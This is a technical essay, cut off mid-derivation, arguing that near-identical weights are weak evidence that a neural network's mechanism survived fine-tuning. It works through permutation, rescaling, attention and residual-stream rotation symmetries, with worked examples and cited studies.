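# Why shared weights are weak evidence that a neural network's mechanism survived further training

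## What it means to say that a mechanism survived further training

A developer first trains a language model on a huge body of text, then trains it further so that it follows instructions, solves mathematics problems or refuses dangerous requests. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks produce their behaviour, often work out a mechanism in one version of a model and want to know whether the next version still has it. A common approach is to compare the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If further training barely changed them, the mechanism is presumably still there. The strength of this inference depends on how weights relate to mechanisms.

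### Weights, layers and training

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by matrices of weights and applies a simple nonlinear operation, such as setting negative values to zero. A neuron is one entry in the intermediate list that a layer computes.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from that vector and adds its result to it. Attention heads carry information between tokens. At each position, a head computes how strongly to draw on each earlier token and adds what it draws to the stream. Groups of neurons called MLP blocks then work on each token separately. Pythia-14M, a very small model from a family released for research, has six layers with four heads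 each, so "layer 4, head 2" identifies a single head.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional training sequence. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights until it predicts the next token of ordinary text well. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers, and finally reinforcement learning (RL) rewards better answers over worse ones. A base model is the network after pretraining, and a post-trained model is the same network after any of the later stages.

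### Function, mechanism and storage

Two programs that add two whole numbers below 100 can compute the same function, meaning that they give the same output for every input, by different mechanisms. One could look up the answer in a table of 10,000 entries, while the other could add the units, carry, and add the tens. A copy of the second program that keeps its digits in different memory cells has the same mechanism but different storage, which in a neural network is the weights.

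Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, followed a small network through training on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network got the training examples right almost at once by memorising them, and only later settled on a general method built from waves of particular frequencies. Nobody could distinguish the two stages by looking at the network's answers to the training examples. More generally, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) holds that a model's success at computing an input-output function leaves open how the model computes it.

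According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation through which they produce the phenomenon. A circuit is the set of components, such as heads, neurons and their connections, that researchers find carrying out a mechanism in a particular network. Circuits and mechanisms do not always correspond one to one. Experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that reproduce the same behaviour and several algorithms that fit the same network. So even within a single model, what counts as the mechanism depends somewhat on how the researcher describes it.

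### When two circuits count as the same

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asked what it means to say that two models have the same circuit. In a companion essay, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M tie adjectives to their nouns. If someone trains the model again from different random starting weights, there is basically no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do this job again, because the heads in a layer work in parallel and their numbering is arbitrary. The layer number does mean something, because layers run in order.

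Trott considers five things that could make the circuits correspond:

- Function: the components do the same job, so that knocking them out changes behaviour in similar ways.
- Position: they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Relations: they connect to other components in the same way. In an induction circuit, for instance, one head finds the previous token and a later head uses that information to continue a repeated phrase.
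- Configuration: they occupy the same region of weight space.

Trott says function is probably the only strictly necessary criterion, and treats the others as further grounds for confidence. The case for configuration is weak, because he bases it on intuition and knew of no study that had examined it for induction heads.

In his own experiment, Trott studied when and where heads that attend to the immediately preceding token form. He looked for them in nine random seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, at 16 points in training. They emerged at around step 1,000 in almost every model, after roughly 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variance. Their location was less consistent. In the 14M model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the experiment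 doesn't show what the models do with the result.

A post-trained model starts as an exact copy of its base model, so its head 2 starts out as the base model's head 2. Position and weights are therefore better clues that two mechanisms are the same here than they are between separately trained networks, but they are still only clues. If a mechanism consists of steps, then function and relations (what each part does and what it feeds into) describe the mechanism itself, whereas position and configuration describe where it is in the network.

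### The parameter criterion

The parameter criterion is the rule that a mechanism survived further training if the weights implementing it are largely unchanged. It usually appears as a step in a longer argument. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions and concluded that post-training changes each block of weights by a small amount "that preserves the block's function". Wang also ran benchmarks on models with exchanged blocks, so his conclusion does not rest only on how little the weights changed. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL leaves most weights unchanged and suggest that this may be why RL preserves pretrained capabilities better than supervised fine-tuning does.

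If every weight in a network is unchanged, so is every mechanism. The parameter criterion extends this rule from identical weights to nearly identical ones, and from the whole network to the part that implements one mechanism. The second extension matters because a circuit can keep exactly its old weights and still behave differently if earlier layers now give it different inputs.

The criterion is appealing partly because it is quick to apply. Wang's comparison takes 22 to 56 seconds per model family on an ordinary processor. It also needs no test inputs, so it doesn't depend on someone choosing inputs that expose a change. Gonzalez and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs of house numbers, then gave it a backdoor meant to make it label any picture with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test pictures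 stayed at 81%. Comparing the model's outputs on clean pictures before and after the change revealed almost nothing.

Researchers may also be able to reuse interpretability tools after further training. They often train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal states into more readable features, but training a new set for every post-trained version takes a lot of compute. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested whether autoencoders trained on the base version of one 7-billion-weight model would also work on its instruction-tuned version. They transferred well at five of the six depths tested and poorly at the deepest. The comparison required training a second set of autoencoders, which a reliable test based on weights would make unnecessary.

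### Four measures of "shared parameters"

People who say two models share their parameters may mean any of four quantities. Here W₀ is a weight matrix before the further training, and W₁ is the same matrix afterwards.

- The share of unchanged entries is the fraction of individual weights that are equal in W₀ and W₁, up to some tolerance.
- The relative weight change is ‖W₁ − W₀‖ / ‖W₀‖, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
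- The cosine similarity of flattened weights treats each matrix as one long list of numbers. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, sums the products and divides by the product of the two norms. Lists that point the same way score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0.
- The overlap of component indices is the fraction of heads or neurons, by layer and number, that belong to the circuits found in both models.

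The share of weights counted as unchanged depends heavily on the tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. By that measure, 68.5% to 96% of weights stayed the same through RL, compared with 6% to 15% through supervised fine-tuning. When they compared two differently fine-tuned copies of one model, 94% of the weights agreed at that tolerance and 100% agreed at a tolerance ten times looser. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counted a weight as changed only if it moved by more than one percent of the standard deviation of its matrix, and found no changed weights after two RL runs. By contrast, *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of the weights changed in every post-trained variant of Qwen3-14B, including the RL variant. These studies used different models and training runs, so the tolerance may not explain the whole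 spread.

The number format also affects how many weights change. Many models store each weight with only eight significant binary digits, so rounding erases any update that is small enough. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) describes a first round of fine-tuning runs in which 77% to 98% of the weights never changed for this reason. When the weights were stored more precisely, almost all of them changed.

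Relative weight change can be measured without choosing a tolerance. In Wang's eight pairs, the average change ranged from 0.006 to 0.156. The change tends to be smaller after RL. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on two models, using the same amount of data and number of steps. The relative change was about 0.0014 on both models after RL, and 0.0035 and 0.0094 after supervised fine-tuning.

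Cosine similarity adds limited evidence, because a small relative change in the weights guarantees a high cosine. If a matrix changes by a fraction ε of its size, the cosine cannot fall below √(1 − ε²). A change of 10% therefore leaves it at 0.995 or higher, and a cosine of 0.99 is compatible with a change of 14%. A high cosine establishes that two sets of weights have a common ancestor, but not that they compute the same thing. Altaf found values of at least 0.99 for seven base and instruction-tuned pairs, but 0.00 between one published fine-tuned model, OLMo 2 1B, and the main release of its supposed base, which means that the two did not start from the same random weights.

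Overlap of component indices is a measure closer to mechanisms, because it requires finding the circuits first. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes earlier work on GPT-2 Medium in which the circuits for two different tasks shared 78% of their attention heads, and notes that such studies treat shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) similarly compares a base model with its post-trained versions head by head. Low overlap is hard to interpret, though. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines strong circuit non-uniqueness as a condition in which two circuits in the same network both reproduce its performance on a task but share few connections. Under that condition, a search could return different heads for the base and post-trained models even if nothing had changed.

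### False mismatch and false match

The parameter criterion can fail in two opposite ways. One is a false mismatch, where the weights differ but the mechanism is the same. Wang produced one deliberately by shuffling the neurons in a middle block of a Qwen2.5 base model, together with their connections, which leaves the block's output the same up to rounding error. The cosine between the block's MLP weights and those of the instruction-tuned version fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) did the same to fine-tuned versions of four public models and removed around 95% of the cosine signal. Comparing component indices can also produce false mismatches, even without deliberate shuffling. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study that followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of Pythia training found that the algorithm stayed stable while the components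 carrying it fluctuated.

In a false match, the weights are nearly the same although the mechanism has changed. Altaf produced an extreme case using the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, which solves 59.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. He added random numbers to its weights, scaled so that the change to each matrix was the same size as in the model's real post-training update. Accuracy fell to between 4% and 5%, whereas the real update produces an assistant that solves 64.5%. Relative weight change is the same for both models. Because training does not add random numbers, the experiment doesn't show how often post-training destroys a mechanism, but it does show that survival can't be inferred from the size of the change. The house-number classifier is a milder case. Gonzalez and colleagues scored each measure by how sharply it separated the model's states before and after the backdoor.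 Weight cosine scored 0.15, while comparing outputs on pictures with the diamond scored 0.62.

The two errors have different causes. False mismatches arise because many settings of the weights encode the same computation. The obvious fix is to undo differences such as the order of the neurons before comparing weights. This doesn't help with false matches, which arise because a network can be very sensitive to small weight changes in some directions. It can even make false matches worse, because searching for the ordering that brings two networks closest together never lowers their measured similarity, since leaving every neuron in place is one of the options. Such a search would therefore never expose Altaf's wrecked model. Detecting the damage requires measuring how the weight change affects the computation, which in practice usually means running the network. Gonzalez and colleagues built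 a measure that ignores reordering and needs no data, but it works only for networks with a special architecture, and they doubt that a tractable equivalent exists for ordinary networks.

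## How reordering neurons and rotating coordinates changes the weights but not the function

When Wang shuffled the neurons in one block of a Qwen2.5 model, he used a symmetry, a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input. All the standard architectures have symmetries, which follow from how the matrices multiply together, so one can derive them without running the network. Some are discrete, such as reordering the neurons, while others are continuous, meaning the weights can change gradually through infinitely many settings while the output stays the same.

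### Reordering neurons

Take a network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the input, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants called biases, and σ is the activation function, a nonlinear operation that acts on each entry separately. Row i of W₁ holds the incoming weights of hidden neuron i, and column i of W₂ holds its outgoing weights.

Let P be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a list by P only reorders it, and multiplying by the transpose Pᵀ restores the old order. Now permute the rows of the first matrix and the columns of the second to match. W₁ becomes PW₁, b₁ becomes Pb₁, and W₂ becomes W₂Pᵀ. The new network computes

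W₂Pᵀ σ(PW₁x + Pb₁) + b₂ = W₂PᵀP σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = f(x)

The first equality holds because σ acts on each entry separately, so reordering the entries before or after applying σ gives the same result. The second holds because PᵀP is the identity matrix. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) give the same derivation in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* and point out that P has to be a permutation because of σ. If P mixed the entries, applying it before σ would not give the same result as applying it after.

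A layer of n neurons has n! orderings, and each gives a different set of weights unless two neurons are identical. Each layer can be reordered independently, so the counts multiply. Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026) therefore write the full set of reorderings in *CrossGMN* as a product with one permutation group per hidden layer. A network with two hidden layers of ten neurons has about 13 trillion equivalent orderings. In LLaMA-2 7B, a language model from Meta, a single MLP block has 11,008 neurons and therefore 11,008! orderings, a number with nearly 40,000 digits.

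A network with two hidden neurons shows how reordering neurons can change the weights without changing the function. Suppose the activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Let W₁ be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, W₂ the row (3, 5), and both biases zero, so that f(x) = 3·ReLU(x₁) + 5·ReLU(x₂). Swapping the neurons turns W₁ into the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and W₂ into (5, 3). On the input (2, −1), the original network has hidden values (2, 0) and the swapped network has hidden values (0, 2), but both output 3·2 = 6. The two networks also agree on every other input.

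Flattened into lists, the two first-layer matrices are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0, every entry has changed, the relative weight change is √2, or 141%, and the neuron that handles x₁ has moved from index 1 to index 2. By all four measures of shared parameters, the break is complete, even though the network still takes the positive part of each input, weights the results by 3 and 5, and adds them.

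Reordering a layer's attention heads also leaves its function unchanged, because the layer adds up the heads' outputs. Trott makes the same point informally, remarking that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

### Rescaling neurons

For any positive number α, ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z). Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α therefore leaves the network's output unchanged, as *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states. Each hidden neuron has its own α, so a layer of n neurons has n continuous symmetries in addition to its n! orderings.

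In the two-neuron network, choosing α = 10 for the first neuron changes its incoming weight from 1 to 10 and its outgoing weight from 3 to 0.3. The cosine between the old and new first layers is 0.77, and the relative weight change is more than 600%. Increasing α further raises the relative change without limit, but the cosine in this example never falls below 0.70. Measures of shared parameters can therefore give conflicting results for a change that leaves the network's function the same.

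Negative values of α don't work, because ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z). The allowed changes depend on the activation function. For tanh, which is common in older networks, tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights preserves the function, but rescaling them does not.

Many current language models use gated MLP blocks, which compute

W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

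SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gate branch can't be rescaled, because doubling SiLU's input doesn't double its output. For example, SiLU(1) is about 0.73 and SiLU(2) is about 1.76. But the W_up branch is linear, so multiplying row i of W_up by any non-zero number c and dividing column i of W_down by c leaves the function unchanged. A gated neuron therefore has one continuous symmetry, as a ReLU neuron does, except that c can also be negative. Reordering the neurons also preserves the function, as before, as long as the rows of W_gate and W_up and the columns of W_down all move together.

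The neurons in a gated MLP block can be reordered and rescaled without changing the block's function, but they can't be combined with one another. Bento and Seabra (2026), in *Gauge Quant*, wanted to rotate the hidden values of such a block, replacing each value with a combination of several. They give two reasons why the rotation can't be absorbed into W_gate and W_up: SiLU acts on each entry separately, and multiplying two rotated lists entry by entry doesn't give the rotated version of their product.

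### Changing the coordinates inside an attention head

An attention head's weights can change in far more ways without changing its function, because no entry-by-entry operation comes between its matrices. For a token with residual-stream vector x, a head computes a query W_Qx, a key W_Kx and a value W_Vx. Each is a short list of numbers, often 128. The dot product between the current token's query and an earlier token's key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The head then averages the values, weighted by those proportions, multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream.

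Consider the values first. If the proportions are a₁, a₂ and so on, and the tokens are y₁, y₂ and so on, the head's output is

W_O (a₁W_Vy₁ + a₂W_Vy₂ + …)

For any invertible 128 × 128 matrix M, replacing W_V with MW_V and W_O with W_OM⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged. Averaging is linear, so M factors out of the average and cancels with M⁻¹. In effect, the head represents its values in different coordinates and then reads them in those same coordinates.

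Queries and keys can be transformed in the same way. The score between a query from x and a key from y is xᵀW_QᵀW_Ky. If we replace W_K with AW_K and W_Q with (Aᵀ)⁻¹W_Q, where A is any invertible matrix, the score becomes xᵀW_QᵀA⁻¹AW_Ky, which equals the original. Zhang and colleagues derived both symmetries for rotations. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses the wider group of all invertible matrices, which can also stretch and shear.

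An invertible 128 × 128 matrix has 16,384 free entries, so each head has 16,384 free dimensions for its values and outputs and, so far, another 16,384 for its queries and keys. If the residual stream is 4,096 wide, W_V and W_O together contain about a million weights, so only 1.6% of their dimensions are free. But moving along those few dimensions can change every weight in both matrices by any amount. Bento and Seabra note that in grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one set of keys and values, the heads in a group have to share the same rotation. That reduces the number of independent changes but not how large each one can be.

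Softmax contributes a smaller symmetry, because adding the same number to all its input scores leaves its output unchanged. If the keys have a bias and no position encoding is applied to the queries and keys, the bias adds the same amount to every score for a given query, so it can take any value without changing the function.

### What rotary position encoding rules out

The derivation for queries and keys assumed that no operation comes between them. Most recent language models insert one to mark word positions, because attention on its own ignores word order. The original transformer instead added a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values to the token vectors before they entered attention. Tran and colleagues show that this pattern only shifts the input and preserves all the symmetries.

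Rotary position encoding works inside the head. It groups the 128 coordinates of a query or key into 64 planes and turns each plane by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each plane has its own speed. In the standard version, the fastest turns by one radian per token and the slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth of that. When a query meets a key, only the difference between their positions matters, and the score becomes

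xᵀW_Qᵀ R_τ W_Ky

where τ is the distance between the two tokens and R_τ is the matrix that turns every plane by the corresponding angle. After the change of coordinates from before, the middle of this expression reads A⁻¹R_τA. The matrices A⁻¹ and A no longer touch, so they cancel only if A commutes with R_τ, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference. And it has to commute for every distance τ.

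A small example shows how the cancellation fails. In a single plane with query (1, 1) and key (1, 0), doubling the first coordinate of every key and halving the first coordinate of every query gives query (½, 1) and key (2, 0). At distance zero there is no turn, and the score is 1 both before and after the change. If the tokens are far enough apart to turn the key by 90 degrees, the original key becomes (0, 1) and scores 1, but the altered key becomes (0, 2) and scores 2. The scores differ because the turn moves the key's doubled value into the second coordinate, which was not halved in the query.

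*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) works out which changes remain. If we treat the two coordinates of a plane as one complex number, the rotary turn multiplies it by another complex number. Such multiplications commute, so we can still turn each plane by a fixed angle and scale it by a fixed positive factor. If every plane has a different speed, nothing else commutes with all the turns. A head of size 128 has 64 planes with two free numbers each, which gives 128 free dimensions, down from 16,384. The freedom to change the values and outputs is unaffected, because rotary encoding doesn't touch them.

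Bento and Seabra count only half as many because they include rotations but not scalings. They decided that this remaining group was too small to be useful for their purposes. Mistaking one group for the other can lower accuracy in practice. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) describes a training method that takes a network's symmetries into account. On a small test transformer with rotary encoding, the version built for per-plane rotations reached an accuracy of 0.977, while a version built for general rotations reached 0.955.

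The count of 128 is exact, but it leaves out changes that are almost symmetries. According to Yao and colleagues, planes that turn at exactly the same speed can mix freely, and the slowest planes turn at nearly the same speed. With the standard speeds, the two slowest planes in a head of size 128 drift apart by only about one degree over 1,000 tokens, so a rotation that mixed them would hardly change any score at that range.

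### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream runs through the whole network, and in many models one can rotate all of it at once without changing the network's function. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this in *SliceGPT* as the basis for a compression method.

A rotation here is a matrix Q with QᵀQ equal to the identity. It preserves lengths and angles, and may include a reflection. Normalisation steps rescale the stream before each block uses it. The simplest kind, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its length, up to a constant. Since rotation doesn't change that length, rotating before or after normalising gives the same result.

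Given that, the construction goes through the network in order:

1. Multiply every token's starting vector by Q, so that the stream begins as Qx instead of x.
2. Multiply each matrix that reads from the stream by Qᵀ on its right. A block then receives QᵀQx, which is x, and computes what it always did.
3. Multiply each matrix that writes to the stream, and its bias if it has one, by Q on the left. The block's contribution arrives already rotated, and adding it to the rotated stream gives the rotated version of the old sum.
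4. Multiply the final matrix, which turns the stream into scores for the next token, by Qᵀ on its right. The predictions are the same as before.

Every block must use the same Q, because all blocks add their outputs to the same stream. *ARO* (2026) describes the symmetry as a coupled rotation of all the matrices that read from or write to the stream. Attention heads are less restricted, since each head can use its own matrix. Even so, a rotation of a stream 4,096 wide has about 8.4 million free parameters.

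Real models need some preparation before their coordinates can be rotated without changing the function. RMSNorm usually has learned gains, one multiplier per coordinate. Because each gain belongs to a particular coordinate, the gains don't commute with a rotation. Multiplying them into the matrices applied to the normalised stream solves this, leaving every gain equal to 1. LayerNorm, an older kind of normalisation, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all the coordinates are equal, so not every rotation preserves the function. Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction into the preceding matrices, which turns a LayerNorm network into an RMSNorm network with the same output.

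A short calculation shows how far such a rotation moves the weights. Take a matrix W that writes to a stream of width d, and suppose that its d singular values, the factors by which it stretches along its main directions, all equal s. Then WWᵀ is s² times the identity. To find the cosine between QW and W, multiply the matrices entry by entry and add up the products. The sum equals s² times the trace of Q, meaning the sum of Q's diagonal entries. Both matrices have squared norm s²d. The cosine is therefore

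trace(Q) / d

The trace of a uniformly random rotation averages 0 and its square averages 1, so the cosine is typically about 1/d in size, or 0.00024 for a width of 4,096. Real matrices stretch some directions more than others, which raises this value. But even in the most extreme case, a matrix with a single non-zero singular value, the typical cosine is 1/√d in size, or 0.016.

The cosine between a model's weights and those of a randomly rotated copy would be about as low as the cosine for Altaf's pair with different random starts. A cosine near zero can therefore come from either unrelated networks or networks that are identical except for their coordinates.

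Engineers use these transformations on models of practical size. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the stream so that its least important directions line up with particular coordinates, then delete those coordinates. They removed up to 25% of the weights from LLaMA-2 70B and kept 99% of its performance on tasks given without examples. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to make a model easier to store and run with four-bit numbers.

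Bento and Seabra briefly trained a small Qwen2.5 model while also learning rotations for its attention values and MLP blocks, and compared it with a control that had the same training without the rotations. (The MLP rotation runs as a separate step.) At full precision, both models had a perplexity of 9.56, where lower means better text prediction. After rounding to four-bit weights, the control's perplexity was 27.69 and the rotated model's was 16.76. They evaluated only one stretch of 2,048 tokens, so the exact figures are rough, but the pattern fits the algebra, which predicts that the two models compute the same function until someone applies an operation, such as rounding, that acts on individual coordinates.

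### Whether the list of symmetries is complete

The known symmetries change a network's weights without changing its function. Undoing them removes all false mismatches only if the reverse is also true, so that whenever two networks compute the same function, some combination of these symmetries connects their weights.

*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits Hecht-Nielsen (1990) for the permutation symmetry, and Sussmann studied equivalent weights in tanh networks in 1992. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) reports an earlier theorem by Vlačić and Bölcskei that, in tanh networks of any depth, all redundancy in the weights comes from reordering neurons and from the sign flips that tanh allows, each confined to a single pair of adjacent layers.

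In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and generic weights, reordering and rescaling neurons are the only weight changes that preserve the function, according to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026). "Generic" means that the weights avoid special coincidences, such as two neurons that cancel exactly. The guarantees for deeper networks are weaker. Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved that if no layer is wider than the one before it, there are whole regions of weight settings in which the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks*, proved a similar result for networks whose layers are all at least as wide as the input. Neither theorem shows that this holds for nearly all weight settings.

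Rolnick and Kording (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, found that some networks have symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling neurons, and that a network drawn at random has a real chance of being one of them. For example, a neuron in the second hidden layer receives only non-negative inputs, because they come out of a ReLU. If its incoming weights and bias are all positive, its own ReLU never receives a negative number, so the neuron behaves as if it had no activation function. Suppose two such neurons compute u and v, and the next layer adds them. If we change the first neuron to compute u + v and have the next layer ignore the second, the output stays the same, but no reordering or rescaling connects the two sets of weights.

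Gegenfurtner and colleagues fully describe the symmetries of one family of three-layer networks with generic weights, and give an efficient test of whether two such networks are equivalent. They also construct networks that have hidden symmetries even though no pair of neighbouring layers has any when taken alone, so a layer-by-layer check would miss them.

Zhang and Bölcskei go further and claim a complete account for all non-degenerate ReLU networks, including pairs with different numbers of layers. They translate each network into a formula of a logic that has truth values between 0 and 1, and prove that two networks compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the axioms of that logic turn one formula into the other. One of their examples matters for the survival of mechanisms. These two networks give the same output for every number x:

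ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The two networks compute the same function by different mechanisms. Both return x if it lies between 0 and 1, and otherwise the nearer of those two limits. The network on the left has two hidden layers. It computes how far x falls short of 1 and subtracts that shortfall from 1. The network on the right has one hidden layer, which passes x through and subtracts any excess over 1.

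A change can preserve a network's function without preserving its mechanism. Reordering, rescaling and rotation preserve both, because they relabel or re-express the intermediate values but keep every step of the computation. A comparison of mechanisms should therefore undo these three changes. If it also undid every other change that preserves the function, it would treat a lookup table for addition and a procedure that carries digits as the same mechanism whenever their answers agreed.

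Tran and colleagues prove the strongest results for attention. They show that if two attention layers give identical outputs for every input, the layers must have the same number of heads, and their weights can differ only by a reordering of heads and the changes of coordinates described above. One theorem covers attention without rotary encoding. Another covers attention with rotary encoding, where the coordinate changes for queries and keys are limited to the smaller, per-plane group.

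Both theorems assume that the weights are generic. One condition is that the heads in a layer compute different scores. If two heads always attended to the same tokens in the same proportions, only the sum of their outputs would matter, so part of one head's output could be moved to the other without changing the function. The other condition is that each head's matrices have full rank, so no coordinate inside the head is redundant. If the keys had no component in some direction, the queries could change in that direction without affecting any score. Tran and colleagues note that weights chosen at random satisfy both conditions with probability one. However, trained weights are not random draws, and a network that nearly violates a condition has near-symmetries that the theorems don't include.

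These theorems don't fully cover language models, for two further reasons. First, the theorems about attention cover only a single layer, and Tran and colleagues know of no complete account of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model. The ReLU results don't provide one, because many current models use SiLU. Second, the theorems concern networks that agree exactly on every possible input. Two models that agree closely on ordinary text may have weights that no exact symmetry connects, so undoing all the known symmetries could still leave false mismatches.

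### Which quantities stay the same

Some quantities have the same value in every symmetric copy of a network, so we can compare them without first aligning the networks. The table lists them for each symmetry, using a head size of 128 and a residual stream 4,096 wide.

| Part of the network | Allowed change | Free dimensions | Unchanged quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | Any order | None (n! copies) | The set of neurons, each with its own weights |
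| ReLU neuron | Positive rescaling | 1 per neuron | Each incoming weight times each outgoing weight |
| Linear branch of a gated neuron | Non-zero rescaling | 1 per neuron | Each W_up weight times each W_down weight |
| Values and outputs of a head | Any invertible change of basis | 16,384 | W_OW_V |
| Queries and keys, no rotary encoding | Any invertible change of basis | 16,384 | W_QᵀW_K |
| Queries and keys, rotary encoding | A turn and a scaling in each plane | 128 | W_QᵀR_τW_K for every distance τ |
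| Residual stream | One rotation throughout | About 8.4 million | Angles between residual-stream vectors |

The last column does not include cosines between keys, although researchers often report them. Suppose a head without rotary encoding has two keys, (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. If we triple the first coordinate of every key and divide the first coordinate of every query by three, the keys become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine rises to 0.8. A query that was (2, 1) becomes (⅔, 1) and still scores 3 against the first key and 1 against the second. The rescaling makes the two keys look similar without changing what the head does.

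Cosine similarity between keys can still change under rotary encoding, even when the function doesn't. Stretching within a plane is no longer possible, but one plane can be scaled more than another, which changes the similarity between keys that extend over both. Yao and colleagues work out what this means for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff can discard different tokens under two settings of the weights that compute the same function. They don't dispute that KeyDiff works in practice, but they object to explaining a model's computation by quantities that can vary while the computation stays fixed.

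They also construct a replacement that does stay fixed: the average squared change in the score when one key is swapped for the other, taken over the queries that the model actually produces. Any change of coordinates that alters the keys also alters the queries to compensate, so the average stays the same. In the example above, the two keys differ only in their second coordinate, which the stretch doesn't change in either keys or queries, so swapping the keys changes each score by the same amount as before.

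One could object that training produces one particular set of weights, so the cosines between its keys are facts about the model that someone will use. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they regard such a fact as specific to those weights and the training procedure that produced them. In their view, a researcher who wants to claim anything more general has to show that it recurs across training runs. The objection is stronger when comparing a model with its fine-tuned copy, since the copy starts out in the same coordinates. How strong it is in that case depends on whether further training moves the weights along the symmetries.

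The product W_QᵀW_K is unaffected by coordinate changes inside the head, but its inputs are residual-stream vectors, so rotating the stream turns it into QW_QᵀW_KQᵀ. The rotation preserves the product's singular values, but these don't specify directions, so two heads that attend to unrelated things could have the same singular values. For a first-layer head without rotary encoding, multiplying the product on both sides by the model's token embeddings gives a table of how strongly each token would attend to each other token, apart from the normalisation step. This table is the same in any coordinates. Deeper in the network, the inputs are no longer plain token vectors, so no such table exists, and two heads can be compared through their products only if both models use the same coordinates for the residual stream. If they do, heads with equal query-key products and equal value-output products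 turn the same inputs into the same outputs, even if their four separate matrices differ.

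## Whether these symmetries matter between a model and its fine-tuned copy

These symmetries may be irrelevant to post-training, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and no step shuffles neurons or rotates the residual stream. Gonzalez and colleagues, who built a measure unaffected by these symmetries, concede that comparing weight matrices directly might work along a single training run, where updates don't arbitrarily reshuffle the weights, but write that it can fail across differently trained models.

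The objection is mostly right for ordinary fine-tuning, partly because of how gradients relate to symmetries and partly because the weights change so little.

### Why the gradient does not point along a symmetry

Training tries to lower the loss, a number that measures how bad the network's predictions are. The gradient is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way. Suppose a continuous symmetry carries the weights θ along a path ψ(θ, α) that starts at θ when α = 0. The network's output stays the same along the path, so the loss does too:

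L(ψ(θ, α)) = L(θ) for every α

Differentiating both sides at α = 0 gives

⟨∇L(θ), s⟩ = 0

where s is the direction in which the path leaves θ, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the symmetry. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive this for any differentiable symmetry. It holds for every batch of training examples, so the random choice of examples adds no push along the symmetry either.

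For a ReLU neuron, let w be the incoming weights, including the bias, and v the outgoing weights. Rescaling makes w longer and v shorter in proportion, so s = (w, −v), and the condition becomes ⟨g_w, w⟩ = ⟨g_v, v⟩, where g_w and g_v are the two parts of the gradient. In the idealised limit of infinitely small steps, called gradient flow, the weights change at the rates −g_w and −g_v. Hence

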